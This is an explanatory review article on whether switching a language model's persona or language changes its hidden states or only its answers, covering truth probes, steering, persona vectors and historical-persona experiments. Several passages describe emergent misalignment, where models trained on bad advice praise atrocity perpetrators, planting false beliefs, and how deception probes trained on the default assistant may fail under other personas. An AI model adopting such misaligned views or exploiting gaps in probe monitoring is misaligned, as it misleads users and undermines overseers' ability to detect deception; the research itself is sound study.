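# Whether switching a language model's persona or language changes its internal representations or only its outputs

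## What the question asks and how hidden states are read

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its answer to a question depends a good deal on the language of the question and on the model's persona, meaning the character or viewpoint it answers from. The persona may be the default "helpful assistant" or another character that a prompt or further training assigns. Researchers who study the internal workings of these models disagree about whether switching persona or language changes the model's internal representation of the world or only its answers.

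One question in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, is how important religion is in your life, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). In an invented example, a model might answer 1 when told to reply as an Egyptian and 3 when told to reply as a Dutch person. With no nationality in the prompt, it might answer 1 when the question is in Arabic and 2 when it is in Dutch. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) put this question and 62 others to ten models in eleven languages. The study's 2025 preprint, which has the same title, reports how much the answers on religion varied across countries. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was .25 when only the language changed, .41 when the question stayed in English and the prompt named a nationality, and .37 among human respondents in the same countries.

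### How far the answers move

Of the 63 items, 39 came from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Hofstede Values Survey Module, which grew out of surveys of employees at a large international company. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté paired each language with one country, repeated every question twelve times with slightly different settings, and collected 332,640 answers. They then checked whether the models' answers differed between countries the way people's answers do.

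An English prompt that named the nationality matched the human data best, with average correlations of .53 on the Hofstede dimensions and .44 on the World Values Survey. Asking in the local language without naming a country gave .10 and .23. Doing both gave .28 and .38, so the local language made the cultural prompt (an instruction or context that names a country or culture) less accurate. Language changed the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but mostly in ways unrelated to how the speakers of those languages differ.

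The models' answers were biased toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan under every kind of prompt, whichever company or country had produced the model. Their answers to Arabic prompts correlated at .69 with those of Germans and of Americans, and at .26 with those of Egyptians. Naming the nationality in English raised the correlation with Egyptians to .48, which is still modest. Whether homosexuality is justifiable is one of the items on which people in different countries disagree most, with a coefficient of variation of .59. The models' answers to it varied by .10 across languages and .29 across named nationalities.

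The default persona was also inconsistent. Without an instruction to reply as a human, models switched between answering as a person and as a machine. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not important at all, with the explanation "As an artificial intelligence, I don't require leisure time".

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. It used 101 World Values Survey questions and thirteen pairings of language and country, and compared four ways of asking. Both measures in the table use a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance between two sets of answers. The shift is the distance from the model's plain English answer, and the last column shows how much closer that shift brought the model to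 the human answers. The ranges cover the four models.

| Framing | Words added to the question | Shift | Movement toward human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | none | .105 to .137 | −.034 to .012 |
| User's country | "I am from [country]." | .150 to .169 | −.007 to .038 |
| Persona | "Answer as if you are from [country]." | .192 to .216 | .019 to .059 |
| Forecast | "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" | .209 to .261 | .019 to .075 |

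The movement toward human answers is small and uneven. The forecast framing reduced GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers from .343 to .270, the second-largest gain of any model. Answers to questions about religion moved much closer to the human answers, but those about trust in institutions hardly moved or moved away, and Qwen3-235B's forecasts for Great Britain, Canada and the United States also moved further from the human answers. The bottom row matters most for the question of what happens inside the model, because under the framing that changed the answers most, the model predicts somebody else's answers instead of taking on a viewpoint. A large change in the answers is therefore poor evidence that anything like a change of viewpoint has taken place.

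An earlier paper, *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024), found a different balance between language and country. It gave six models 54 simulated identities, built from nine nationalities, two genders and three ages. Asking in Chinese instead of English changed the values the models expressed, while changing the simulated nationality barely did. The models were from the Llama 2 generation, and later ones probably respond more to a named country. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis on eight models and eight countries, found that naming the country often brings answers closer to the human benchmark, though very unevenly. It also found that a personal name that only hints at a background is a weaker and less reliable cue.

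These studies count chosen answers, so they miss any change too small to alter the choice. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a finer measure. They ask a question with two options, A and B, under two personas that differ in one attribute, and measure the change in the log odds of A. If a risk-tolerant persona gives A a probability of .8 and a cautious one gives it .5, the log odds fall from 1.39 to 0, a persona effect of 1.39. Across 57 attributes, they found that training strengthened some effects and weakened others. In OLMo-3, an open model, the first stage of fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effects of gender shrank in all three tasks.

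These measurements cover only the model's outputs, and quite different internal changes could produce the same answers. Telling those changes apart requires examining the model's internals, so most of the evidence about them comes from open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can inspect.

### Hidden states and the tools for reading them

A model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. One can think of it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

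Each layer computes an update from the token's current state and the states of earlier tokens, then adds it to the current state rather than replacing it. This running sum is called the residual stream. For example, the token "bank" enters the first layer with the same numbers in "the river bank" and "the savings bank". The layers then add information from "river" or "savings", and the two states for "bank" gradually become different.

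Much of the research rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that properties correspond to directions in this space. In the formal version given in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a property such as politeness has a unit vector $\hat{d}$ such that the projection $h \cdot \hat{d}$ of a hidden state $h$ rises as the property becomes more present. The state for "could you possibly shut the door" would lie further along the politeness direction than the state for "shut the door". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are roughly directions, from a strong form, in which nearly all of them are. It also notes that directions can drift across layers or languages, which is much of what is in dispute here. A model also has to represent far more features than it has dimensions. *High-Dimensional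 Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that the features share the space as overlapping directions, so moving a state along one of them also moves it a little along others.

One way to find a direction is to take pairs of opposites. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, insert a word into five short prompts, such as "When you hear 'lawyer', what comes to mind?", record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, and average the five. From ten pairs of opposite words they then build a semantic axis $a$ as the average difference:

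$$a = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left(h(\text{pos}_j) - h(\text{neg}_j)\right)$$

For a good–bad axis, the positive words would be "good" and its near-synonyms, and the negative words would be their opposites. Kozlowski and colleagues built 33 such axes separately under each persona.

To compare two directions one takes their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In Llama 3.1 8B the kind–cruel axis lies close to the good–bad axis. The liberal–conservative axis, when no persona is set, is nearly at right angles to it. The whole pattern of such angles and distances is the model's concept geometry.

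A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on labelled examples instead of opposites. It learns one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant, and outputs a score. Kozlowski and colleagues trained a truth probe on pairs of statements that differ in one detail, such as whether *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a 1968 science fiction film or a 1968 romantic comedy. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports that a probe on the hidden states of a question can predict whether the answer will be truthful before the model has written any of it. Researchers can apply a probe unchanged in a new context (a frozen probe) or train it again there (a refitted probe). The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

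Probes and axes only measure hidden states, while steering changes them by adding a chosen direction as the model runs. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) derives directions for genres of text. Its fantasy direction is associated with words like "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", so adding it should push a story toward fantasy. Because the size of the push matters, Kozlowski and colleagues add a vector one third as long as the hidden state, which gives every axis a proportionally equal push. If the answers change as expected, the direction is one the model uses and not just a pattern that happens to be in its hidden states.

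Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the hidden state from another run. For example, while a model completes "The capital of Italy is", a researcher can replace its hidden state at a middle layer with the one from a run on "The capital of France is". If the answer becomes Paris, the copied state contained information about the country. A more precise version replaces only the part of the state that lies along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) discusses a direction that records which of two names comes first in a sentence. Setting the state's projection onto that direction to its opposite value has the same effect on the output as swapping the names in the text.

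### Why the literal question has a trivial answer

Taken literally, the question of whether a persona or a language changes a model's internal representations is easy to answer. A prompt never changes the weights, the fixed numbers that are set in training and shared by every conversation, so in that sense the model stays the same. Only fine-tuning a persona into the model would change them. But each hidden state depends on all the text before it, so any change to earlier text changes the later states. This is true of an instruction like "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and also of an extra comma. Changing the language replaces the tokens themselves, so the states differ from the first layer on.

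A language model computes the probabilities for its next token from the last hidden state by a fixed rule, so if two prompts lead to different probabilities, their last hidden states must also differ. Switching persona or language therefore cannot change only the outputs. The useful question is which part of the hidden state changes, and in what pattern.

### Three substantive answers

On one version of the "only the outputs" answer, the part of the hidden state that records whether a claim is true, or what a word means, is the same under every persona. The persona is represented elsewhere in the state, and later layers combine the two to produce an answer in character, much as an actor can play a flat-earther without forgetting that the earth is round. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests this with a truth probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements and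 applied to Llama 3.3 70B while it plays historical people. The main comparison uses only statements that are false by today's knowledge. The person being played would have believed some of them, as Darwin believed his own mistaken theory of heredity, and would have rejected others on the same topics. If the persona doesn't change how the model represents truth, the probe should score both kinds equally low, however confidently the model in character asserts the first kind.

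A second answer is that a persona moves every hidden state by roughly the same vector. Write $h_0(x)$ for the state that stands for an item $x$ (a word or a statement) under the default assistant, and $h_c(x)$ for its state under persona $c$. Then

$$h_c(x) \approx h_0(x) + v_c$$

with one $v_c$ for all items. The whole map slides across the table and the distances on it stay as they were. Work that represents a character trait as a single "persona vector", or places all personas along one "Assistant Axis", lends itself to this picture.

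The third answer is that the relations between concepts change, so no single vector can capture the difference. Kozlowski and colleagues start from older methods, in which word representations trained separately on different groups' writings arrange the same words differently. A language model has learned from all of those groups at once, and a persona prompt may activate one group's arrangement. "Liberal" might then be closer to "good" under one political persona and closer to "bad" under another.

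More than one of these answers can hold for the same model. A persona could shift a whole set of representations together and also rearrange some of them relative to the rest, and it could do both to political words while leaving the representation of water's boiling point unchanged. This matters for people who monitor models for deception or harmful intent, because they commonly train a probe on the default assistant and keep using it afterward. Whether the probe still works when the model adopts another persona depends on which of the three answers holds for the property it tracks.

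### A two-dimensional example

The difference between the second and third answers is easiest to see with two numbers per hidden state instead of 4,096. Suppose axis A runs from its negative end at (0,0) to its positive end at (2,0), and axis B runs from (0,0) to (0,2). The axes are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. A probe with weights (1,0) reads the first number of any state. If it outputs "yes" when that number is above 1, it outputs "yes" for A's positive end, where the number is 2, and "no" for the other endpoints, where it is 0.

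Adding (3,1) to every point moves axis A so that it runs from (3,1) to (5,1), and axis B so that it runs from (3,1) to (3,3). As differences they are still (2,0) and (0,2), so their cosine is still 0. But every probe reading rises by 3, so the probe now classifies every point as a yes. Raising its threshold from 1 to 4 completely restores its calibration.

Now suppose that, from the original positions, only B's positive end moves, from (0,2) to (2,2). Axis B becomes the difference (2,2), and its cosine with A is $4/(2\sqrt{8}) \approx 0.71$, so two previously unrelated concepts are now related. The probe's reading of B's positive end rises from 0 to 2, while its other readings stay the same. No new threshold can separate the positive ends of A and B, because the probe reads 2 for both.

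| Change | Cosine of A and B | Reading at A's positive end | Reading at B's positive end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Add (3,1) to every point | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Move B's positive end to (2,2) | 0.71 | 2 | 2 |
| Turn the whole plane a quarter clockwise | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first of these results holds in any number of dimensions. A semantic axis is an average of differences $h_c(\text{pos}) - h_c(\text{neg})$, and a shared $v_c$ cancels in each one, so a purely uniform shift cannot change these axes or the cosines between them. It can change the cosine between a single word's state and an axis, because the shift does not cancel in a single state. For example, the point (0,2) is at right angles to A, but the shift moves it to (3,3), where its cosine with A is 0.71. Of the two measures Kozlowski and colleagues use, the angles between axes are therefore the stricter test, and a change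 in where words fall along an axis needs more careful interpretation.

A change that differs from item to item is therefore evidence against a purely uniform shift, but not evidence that the relations between concepts have changed. In the last row of the table, rotating the whole plane lowers one reading by 2 and raises the other by 2. No uniform shift could do this, yet A and B are as unrelated as before. On such a model, a frozen probe would fail badly and a refitted one would work perfectly. Showing that the relations have changed requires comparing angles or distances measured within each context. No shift in a real model will be exactly uniform, so the useful findings are how much of the change a single vector accounts for and whether the rest follows the content of the persona or is noise.

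## The view that switching changes only what the model says

The view that a persona changes a model's answers but not its internal representation of the world draws heavily on an account of chatbots as role-players. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) start from the fact that a language model continues text in whatever way its training data makes likely. If the text opens by describing a friendly, knowledgeable assistant, the model will probably continue with what such an assistant would say. They describe this as playing a part, and the part changes if the conversation describes a different character. They explain some factual errors in the same way. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as the champions, as a well-informed person in 2018 would have done.

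On this account, the model has no true self behind the characters it plays. Shanahan and colleagues compare a character to the secret object in a game of twenty questions. The model never settles on an object. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so regenerating the final answer may produce a different object that fits just as well. A character is likewise a range of possibilities that narrows as the conversation goes on. They take no position on whether the model represents these characters internally. They also limit the account to base models, which have had no fine-tuning, and warn that the distinction between a model and its characters may start to break down after fine-tuning.

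Any prediction about hidden states therefore has to be inferred from the account, roughly as follows. The same weights have to continue a letter by Darwin, a textbook that corrects him and a novel in which he appears, so the model has to represent both what is true and who is speaking. Storing one set of facts and the speaker's identity takes less capacity than storing separate facts for every speaker or language. A truth probe should then give a statement the same score under every persona, and the persona should be encoded along other directions. The shared facts would be the modern ones, because accurate facts help to predict more text than Darwin's mistakes do. The default assistant would be one more persona, with no special status.

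Some experiments that plant false claims in models fit this view. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. Afterward, the model acted as if the claim were true when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) told it that it was Qwen3, but not otherwise. It had apparently learned a fact about a character and used it only when playing that character. However, this evidence comes only from the model's outputs, not its internal representations.

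Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false statements into the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, for example that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. They then used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a middle-layer hidden state into the words it pushes the model toward, and counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the unmodified model, these words appeared far more often with a false fact in the prompt than with none. Because the unmodified model rarely asserts such facts as its own knowledge, for the main comparison they read its hidden states on text that a fine-tuned model had written. Readings taken on the prompt alone gave similar results.

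They also fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of invented facts, with the relevant fact stated in the prompt each time. After this, a new false fact in the prompt produced no more of these words than a true one. So an ordinary prompt can include a false claim without removing the model's internal signs that the claim is false, but training can remove them. However, planting a fact differs from assigning a persona, and a persona prompt usually doesn't state the disputed claims.

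### The historical-persona study

The most direct test of the view is *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black. They chose historical characters because it is fairly clear what such people would have believed and whether those beliefs are true. The fifteen personas include Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and a few generic figures such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, another language model wrote 120 statements of each kind.

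The main comparison is between falsehoods the persona would believe, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light" for Darwin, and matched falsehoods the persona would reject, such as "The Sun orbits the Earth". The truth probe scores both kinds almost equally low under the default assistant.

Sturgeon and colleagues created the personas in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in four ways:

- A system prompt gave the character's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
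- In-context facts were up to 32 short questions and answers about the person's life, without the person's name.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on in-character answers to 300 questions, and the researchers kept the system prompt in place when they tested it.
- Character training used Open Character Training, a more elaborate method designed to give a model a lasting personality.

For contrast, they used emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Their main examples came from models trained on bad medical advice.

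How well the personas took hold depended on the method. On Llama, a judge model rated 100% of answers as in character under the system prompt and 98.4% after fine-tuning, but only 50.4% with 32 in-context facts, because the model often recognized famous people but missed obscure ones entirely. A model can evidently call itself Darwin without adopting much of Darwin's outlook. When the judge scored from 0 to 100 how far the answers reflected the character's worldview, it gave 59 for the system prompt, 87 for fine-tuning and 30 for in-context facts.

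### Truth scores and challenges

To compare the methods, Sturgeon and colleagues put probe scores on a scale where 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. The lift is how far false claims move up this scale.

They also tested the models' behavior, with methods adapted from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). In the challenge test, the model asserts a claim and the user answers "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model classifies the reply as defending the claim, retracting it, hedging or making no sense. A separate test checks whether the model reasons from the claim, using a follow-up question whose answer depends on it. The table gives the main results for Llama.

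| Model | False claims | Lift | Rate of defending them | Rate for comparison claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | persona-believed | +0.05 | 14% | 0.5% (matched falsehoods) |
| Character training | persona-believed | +0.124 | 62% | 13.5% (matched falsehoods) |
| Emergent misalignment | misaligned | +0.28 | 56% | 35% (true statements) |

The results for the fine-tuned personas largely fit the role-play account. The personas almost always spoke in character, but the probe's reading hardly changed and they usually gave up the claim when first challenged. They didn't simply retract whatever a user questioned, since 65% of the time they defended true statements that the character would have accepted. They reasoned from falsehoods the persona believes 34.5% of the time. Qwen's fine-tuned personas behaved similarly, with 17% for defending and 26% for reasoning.

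Character training and emergent misalignment fit the view much less well. After character training, Llama also gave lower truth scores to modern discoveries that the persona would have rejected, such as continental drift when the persona was Darwin, and it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Emergent misalignment raised the truth scores of false claims on subjects far from medicine, including claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the perpetrators.

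Listing the lifts in a single column makes them look more comparable than they are. The +0.28 is the average for atrocity denial and praise of perpetrators, which rose the most of thirteen groups of claims. The average over all thirteen is about +0.11, and the lift for plain factual falsehoods was +0.01. The character-training figure measures how much further falsehoods the persona believes moved than matched ones, and it comes from layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, it is +0.201.

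The amount of training also matters. When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 in-character examples for Ada Lovelace, her false beliefs rose by +0.17, compared with +0.44 for the misaligned claims of a model trained on the same number of bad-advice examples. The Lovelace model defended its false claims 3% of the time and reasoned from them 26% of the time, compared with 46% and 91% for the misaligned model. The amount of training therefore does not fully explain the difference between playing a character and emergent misalignment, but +0.05 is probably too low as a general estimate of the effect of fine-tuning a persona.

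### What a retraction shows

Giving up a claim under mild pressure doesn't necessarily show that the model never believed it, because the retraction can be in character. In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the fine-tuned Darwin first asserts that the aether fills all of space. When the user objects, he replies, entirely in character, that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

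The 14% is harder to interpret than it seems, because the instructions for Darwin describe him as modest, cautious in speculation and willing to admit uncertainty. A model that had completely taken on Darwin's view of physics might therefore give the same reply when challenged. The same modest character stands by true statements much more often, 65% of the time, which weakens this objection. But Darwin had better reasons to be sure of natural selection than of the aether, so a faithful portrayal would also defend natural selection more often.

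Emergent misalignment has the opposite problem. Those models defended false claims at high rates in every group, including ordinary factual errors whose truth scores had barely moved, so a model can evidently defend a claim that its probe still scores as false. A general tendency to defend any claim can't explain the whole result, because the models defended misaligned falsehoods more often than truths (56% against 35%).

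For the fine-tuned personas, the two measures agree to some extent. Sturgeon and colleagues compared probe scores for 1,800 falsehoods that the personas believed with the model's replies when challenged. The model defended about 7% of the falsehoods with scores one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those with scores one standard deviation above it. The correlation within a persona was weak, averaging .21, but it held in 14 of the 15 personas. It was still .15 when they used the change in each score instead of the score itself, which makes it less likely that the correlation arose only because some statements were more plausible from the start.

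### Why persona-believed falsehoods fall less

Personas created by prompts change the probe's scores, by different amounts for different statements, so they do affect the truth representation. The table shows the average changes on Llama at layer 30, relative to the model without a persona. The scores here are raw log odds, so 0 means an estimated 50% chance that the statement is true, and −1.1 means a 25% chance.

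| Kind of statement | Change under system prompt | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truths | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| Egregious falsehoods | −1.99 | −2.11 |
| Truths the persona would accept | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Modern truths | −1.73 | −1.18 |
| Matched falsehoods | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| Persona-believed falsehoods | −0.91 | −0.07 |

Every score falls, but persona-believed falsehoods fall least. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference between the two kinds of falsehood the protection gap. If $\Delta_{\text{believed}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{matched}}$ are the changes in their average scores, then

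$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{matched}}$$

Under the system prompt, this difference is −0.91 − (−1.88), or +0.97. It is positive because the persona lowers the probe's truth score for the aether by less than it lowers the score for falsehoods that Darwin would have rejected.

Layer 30 is a poor place to take this measurement. Sturgeon and colleagues trained the probe on plain sentences, without the special formatting that surrounds a chat message. When they tested it on ordinary true and false statements in chat format, it ranked a true statement above a false one about 92% of the time at layer 56 of Llama, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The weak correlation between probe scores and defending a claim also comes from layer 30. The gap is still there at layer 56, however, where the probe works:

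| Method | Gap at layer 56 (raw) | Personas with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| In-context facts | +0.46 | 15 of 15 |
| System prompt | +0.86 | 15 of 15 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.93 | 15 of 15 |
| Character training | +0.56 | 14 of 15 |

The effects of a system prompt (+0.86) and emergent misalignment (+0.28) on a model's representation of truth can't be compared directly, because they are in different units. The gaps are in raw log odds, while the lifts are fractions of the distance between an average falsehood and an average truth. A gap that is large in log odds can be a small fraction of that distance. For in-context facts in Qwen, the gap at layer 24 is +1.18 in log odds but +0.033 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 3% of the distance.

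The gap is small, but it is evidence against the simplest version of "only the outputs change", in which a statement has the same truth score under every persona. It is also evidence against a uniform shift, which would change every probe score by the same amount, as in the two-dimensional example, and so could not create a gap between two kinds of falsehood. On Llama, the system prompt created a gap in the same direction for all fifteen personas, which random variation would almost never do.

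A uniform shift may still explain much of the change. The six changes under the system prompt average −1.75, and a uniform drop of that size would account for most of each row. Subtracting it leaves +0.84 for persona-believed falsehoods and −0.63 for ordinary truths. Given the weakness of layer 30, this looks like a broad shift plus a smaller change that depends on what the persona believes. This doesn't show that the persona has rearranged the relations between concepts, because a rotation of the whole space can also change some scores more than others.

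### How much of the gap comes from the persona

Some of the gap on Llama appears without the right persona. Sturgeon and colleagues found a gap of +0.88 with 32 facts about the right person's life, +0.67 with facts about the other fourteen people, and +0.33 with encyclopedia-style facts in the same format. So about three quarters of the effect came from a context full of historical biography, and the rest depended on the particular person. These figures also come from layer 30.

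On Qwen, by contrast, only the right person's facts produced a positive gap, while other people's facts gave −0.27. This is better evidence that the persona matters, but other results on Qwen are less consistent than on Llama. Under a system prompt, the gap was positive for just 9 of the 15 personas, barely more than expected by chance. The finding that prompts protect a persona's false beliefs therefore rests mostly on Llama.

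The effect was also one-sided. A model that had adopted Darwin's worldview should lower its score for continental drift, which he would have rejected, more than its score for natural selection. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind with a system prompt, in-context facts or fine-tuning. They suggest that these methods select a character the model can already play. Character training did lower the scores of truths the persona would have rejected, clearly on Llama and more weakly on Qwen, so they describe it as partly crossing from role-play into a changed worldview.

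Some of the fine-tuning results also depend on which probe is used. The gap of +0.93 at layer 56 comes from a frozen probe. With a probe refitted to each fine-tuned model and the 0-to-1 scale, the gap was −0.029, which is close to zero. Character training showed the reverse, with a larger gap from the refitted probe (+0.201) than from the frozen one (+0.04). The emergent-misalignment result is firmer because both probes found a lift for atrocity denial on Llama, +0.29 with the refitted probe and +0.48 with the frozen one.

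### Truth or plausibility

A truth probe learns whatever best separates the true and false statements in its training data. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that this may be coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Falsehoods the persona would believe are especially open to this problem because they sounded reasonable to educated people. In a text by Darwin, a sentence about the aether is much more likely than one about the Sun orbiting the Earth. A probe that partly tracks how well a statement fits its context would produce the gap even if the model's representation of truth had not changed.

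Their main answer is a second probe, trained to tell persona-believed falsehoods from matched ones. It was right 95% of the time, and its direction was almost at right angles to that of the truth probe (a cosine of −0.003). This fits the role-play account rather well, because information about what the character would say seems to be separate from information about what is true. But it only partly addresses the concern about plausibility, because in a space with thousands of dimensions many directions can separate the same two groups of sentences, and another of those directions might overlap with the truth probe.

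An older hypothesis, from *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi et al., 2024), is that models learn to recognize truthful and untruthful kinds of speaker because the texts each kind produces share features. If so, a truth probe may partly measure how reliable the speaker seems. The broad fall in scores under a historical persona could then mean that the model treats a Victorian naturalist as a less reliable source than its usual assistant. This would explain the large drop in scores even for ordinary truths, but not why the drop is so small for the persona's own errors.

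The strongest evidence against the view comes from Slocum and colleagues, who also used Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 24 false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F, and for each one chose the most effective of 20 system prompts written to be as convincing as possible. The prompted model used the false facts in practical tasks and estimates, but it often abandoned them in a debate with another model. This behavior is what one would expect of role-play, but ordinary truth probes scored most of the planted claims as true and the correct alternatives as false. The main exceptions were the most absurd claims. In the historical-persona study, by contrast, prompts had not moved the scores of falsehoods the persona believed anywhere near those of true statements.

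The two results may not conflict. The persona prompts described a person and left the model to infer his view of the aether, whereas the prompts of Slocum and colleagues argued for the claim that the probe then scored. If a truth probe responds in part to agreement with the preceding text, the planted claims would score high for that reason alone. The studies also used probes at different layers (35 and 56), trained on differently formatted statements. Slocum and colleagues conclude from the debates that prompting doesn't produce real belief. In a smaller model, they found that probes trained to detect planted falsehoods could still pick out the prompted ones.

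*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* goes further and argues that no current measure can distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing belief in it. It suggests testing harmful beliefs, since a model might refuse to role-play those. Models with emergent misalignment, which praise mass murderers, would seem to pass that test, but the training that produces emergent misalignment may also weaken the tendency to refuse. A more useful experiment for the historical personas would be to give the Darwin persona a system prompt that also argues for the aether at length. If the probe then scored the aether as true, the difference between the two studies would come from stating the claim in the prompt. A persona that only implies its beliefs would then remain a fairly good example of a model changing little besides what it says.

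## The view that a persona is a shift along a direction

On this second view, a persona is a position in a largely stable space, where directions such as truth and politeness keep their meaning. Llama's truth scores fell for every kind of statement under a historical persona, as expected if the persona moved all of the model's hidden states the same way.

### Characters learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect such a space. It extends the role-play account to models that have had further training. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns a range of characters. Post-training, the later stages that turn it into a chatbot, then narrows down which of them "the Assistant" is. Each training example serves as evidence, making characters who would give that answer more likely and the others less likely.

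The conversation narrows the choice further. In the formal statement of the persona selection model, post-training leaves a probability distribution over Assistant personas, which the context then conditions. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

$$p(c \mid \text{context}) \propto p(\text{context} \mid c)\, p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of persona $c$ after post-training. Suppose a prompt shows the Assistant agreeing to dozens of harmful requests. That text is far more probable if the Assistant is a character who agrees to everything, so the model will probably agree to the next request as well.

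If this view is right, a model should represent the Assistant with the same directions it uses for other characters. The forum version of the persona selection model lists several cases, including a direction in Claude Opus 4.5 for holding back one's true thoughts. This direction is active both when the model withholds something it knows and when it reads stories about people who hide their feelings. Marks and colleagues caution that directions inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones learned later, in which case researchers would find mostly inherited directions regardless of how common each kind is.

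Selecting a character need not mean moving along a direction. A model could instead select a conservative character by activating a conservative's arrangement of concepts (the third answer). The persona selection model supports a shared vocabulary of directions more than a uniform shift, so evidence for the shift has to come from measurements. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model, also worked on two of the main sets of measurements, those of persona vectors and the Assistant Axis.

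### How a persona vector is made

Chen, Arditi, Sleight, Evans and Lindsey introduced persona vectors in a 2025 paper of that name. A persona vector is the average hidden state when a model shows a character trait minus the average when it does not. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow the same procedure with small changes. For the trait "evil", it goes like this:

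1. Write two opposed instructions, one that calls for an evil character and one that calls for a harmless one.
2. Collect the model's answers to 20 questions, with five wordings of the instruction. One question asks what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet that is full of cash.
3. Have a second model score every answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and throw out the answers that fail on either.
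4. At one layer, average the hidden states over all the tokens of each remaining answer, and then over the answers.
5. Subtract the harmless average from the evil one.

In symbols, $v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$. Chen and colleagues gave the instructions in system prompts. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead described a character called Alex and asked what he would do.

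One of the vector's two uses is monitoring, which means projecting new hidden states onto $v$. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that system prompts, examples in the prompt and training data can all raise or lower this projection. This suggests that a persona assigned by a prompt and one instilled by training shift the model's hidden states along the same direction.

The other use is steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues add the vector at every step of writing,

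$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of a hidden state at that layer and $c$ sets the push as a fraction of it. In the base version of OLMo-3 7B, the evil vector raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100. The effect was larger in dialogue (+21.5) than in narration (+6.7), although the vector came from neither format. The scores also varied a great deal. In the format the vector did come from, the average rise was 11.2 points and the standard deviation was 26.5, so the push probably turned a minority of answers very evil and left most of them alone.

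### How early the directions form

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from 17 released copies of OLMo-3, each saved at a different point in its training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from those early copies still steered the finished chat model, so post-training evidently did not create the directions for these traits from scratch. Some traits developed more slowly, and the vector for humor barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

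A second model, Apertus 8B, gave similar results, except that vectors for evil extracted before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version.

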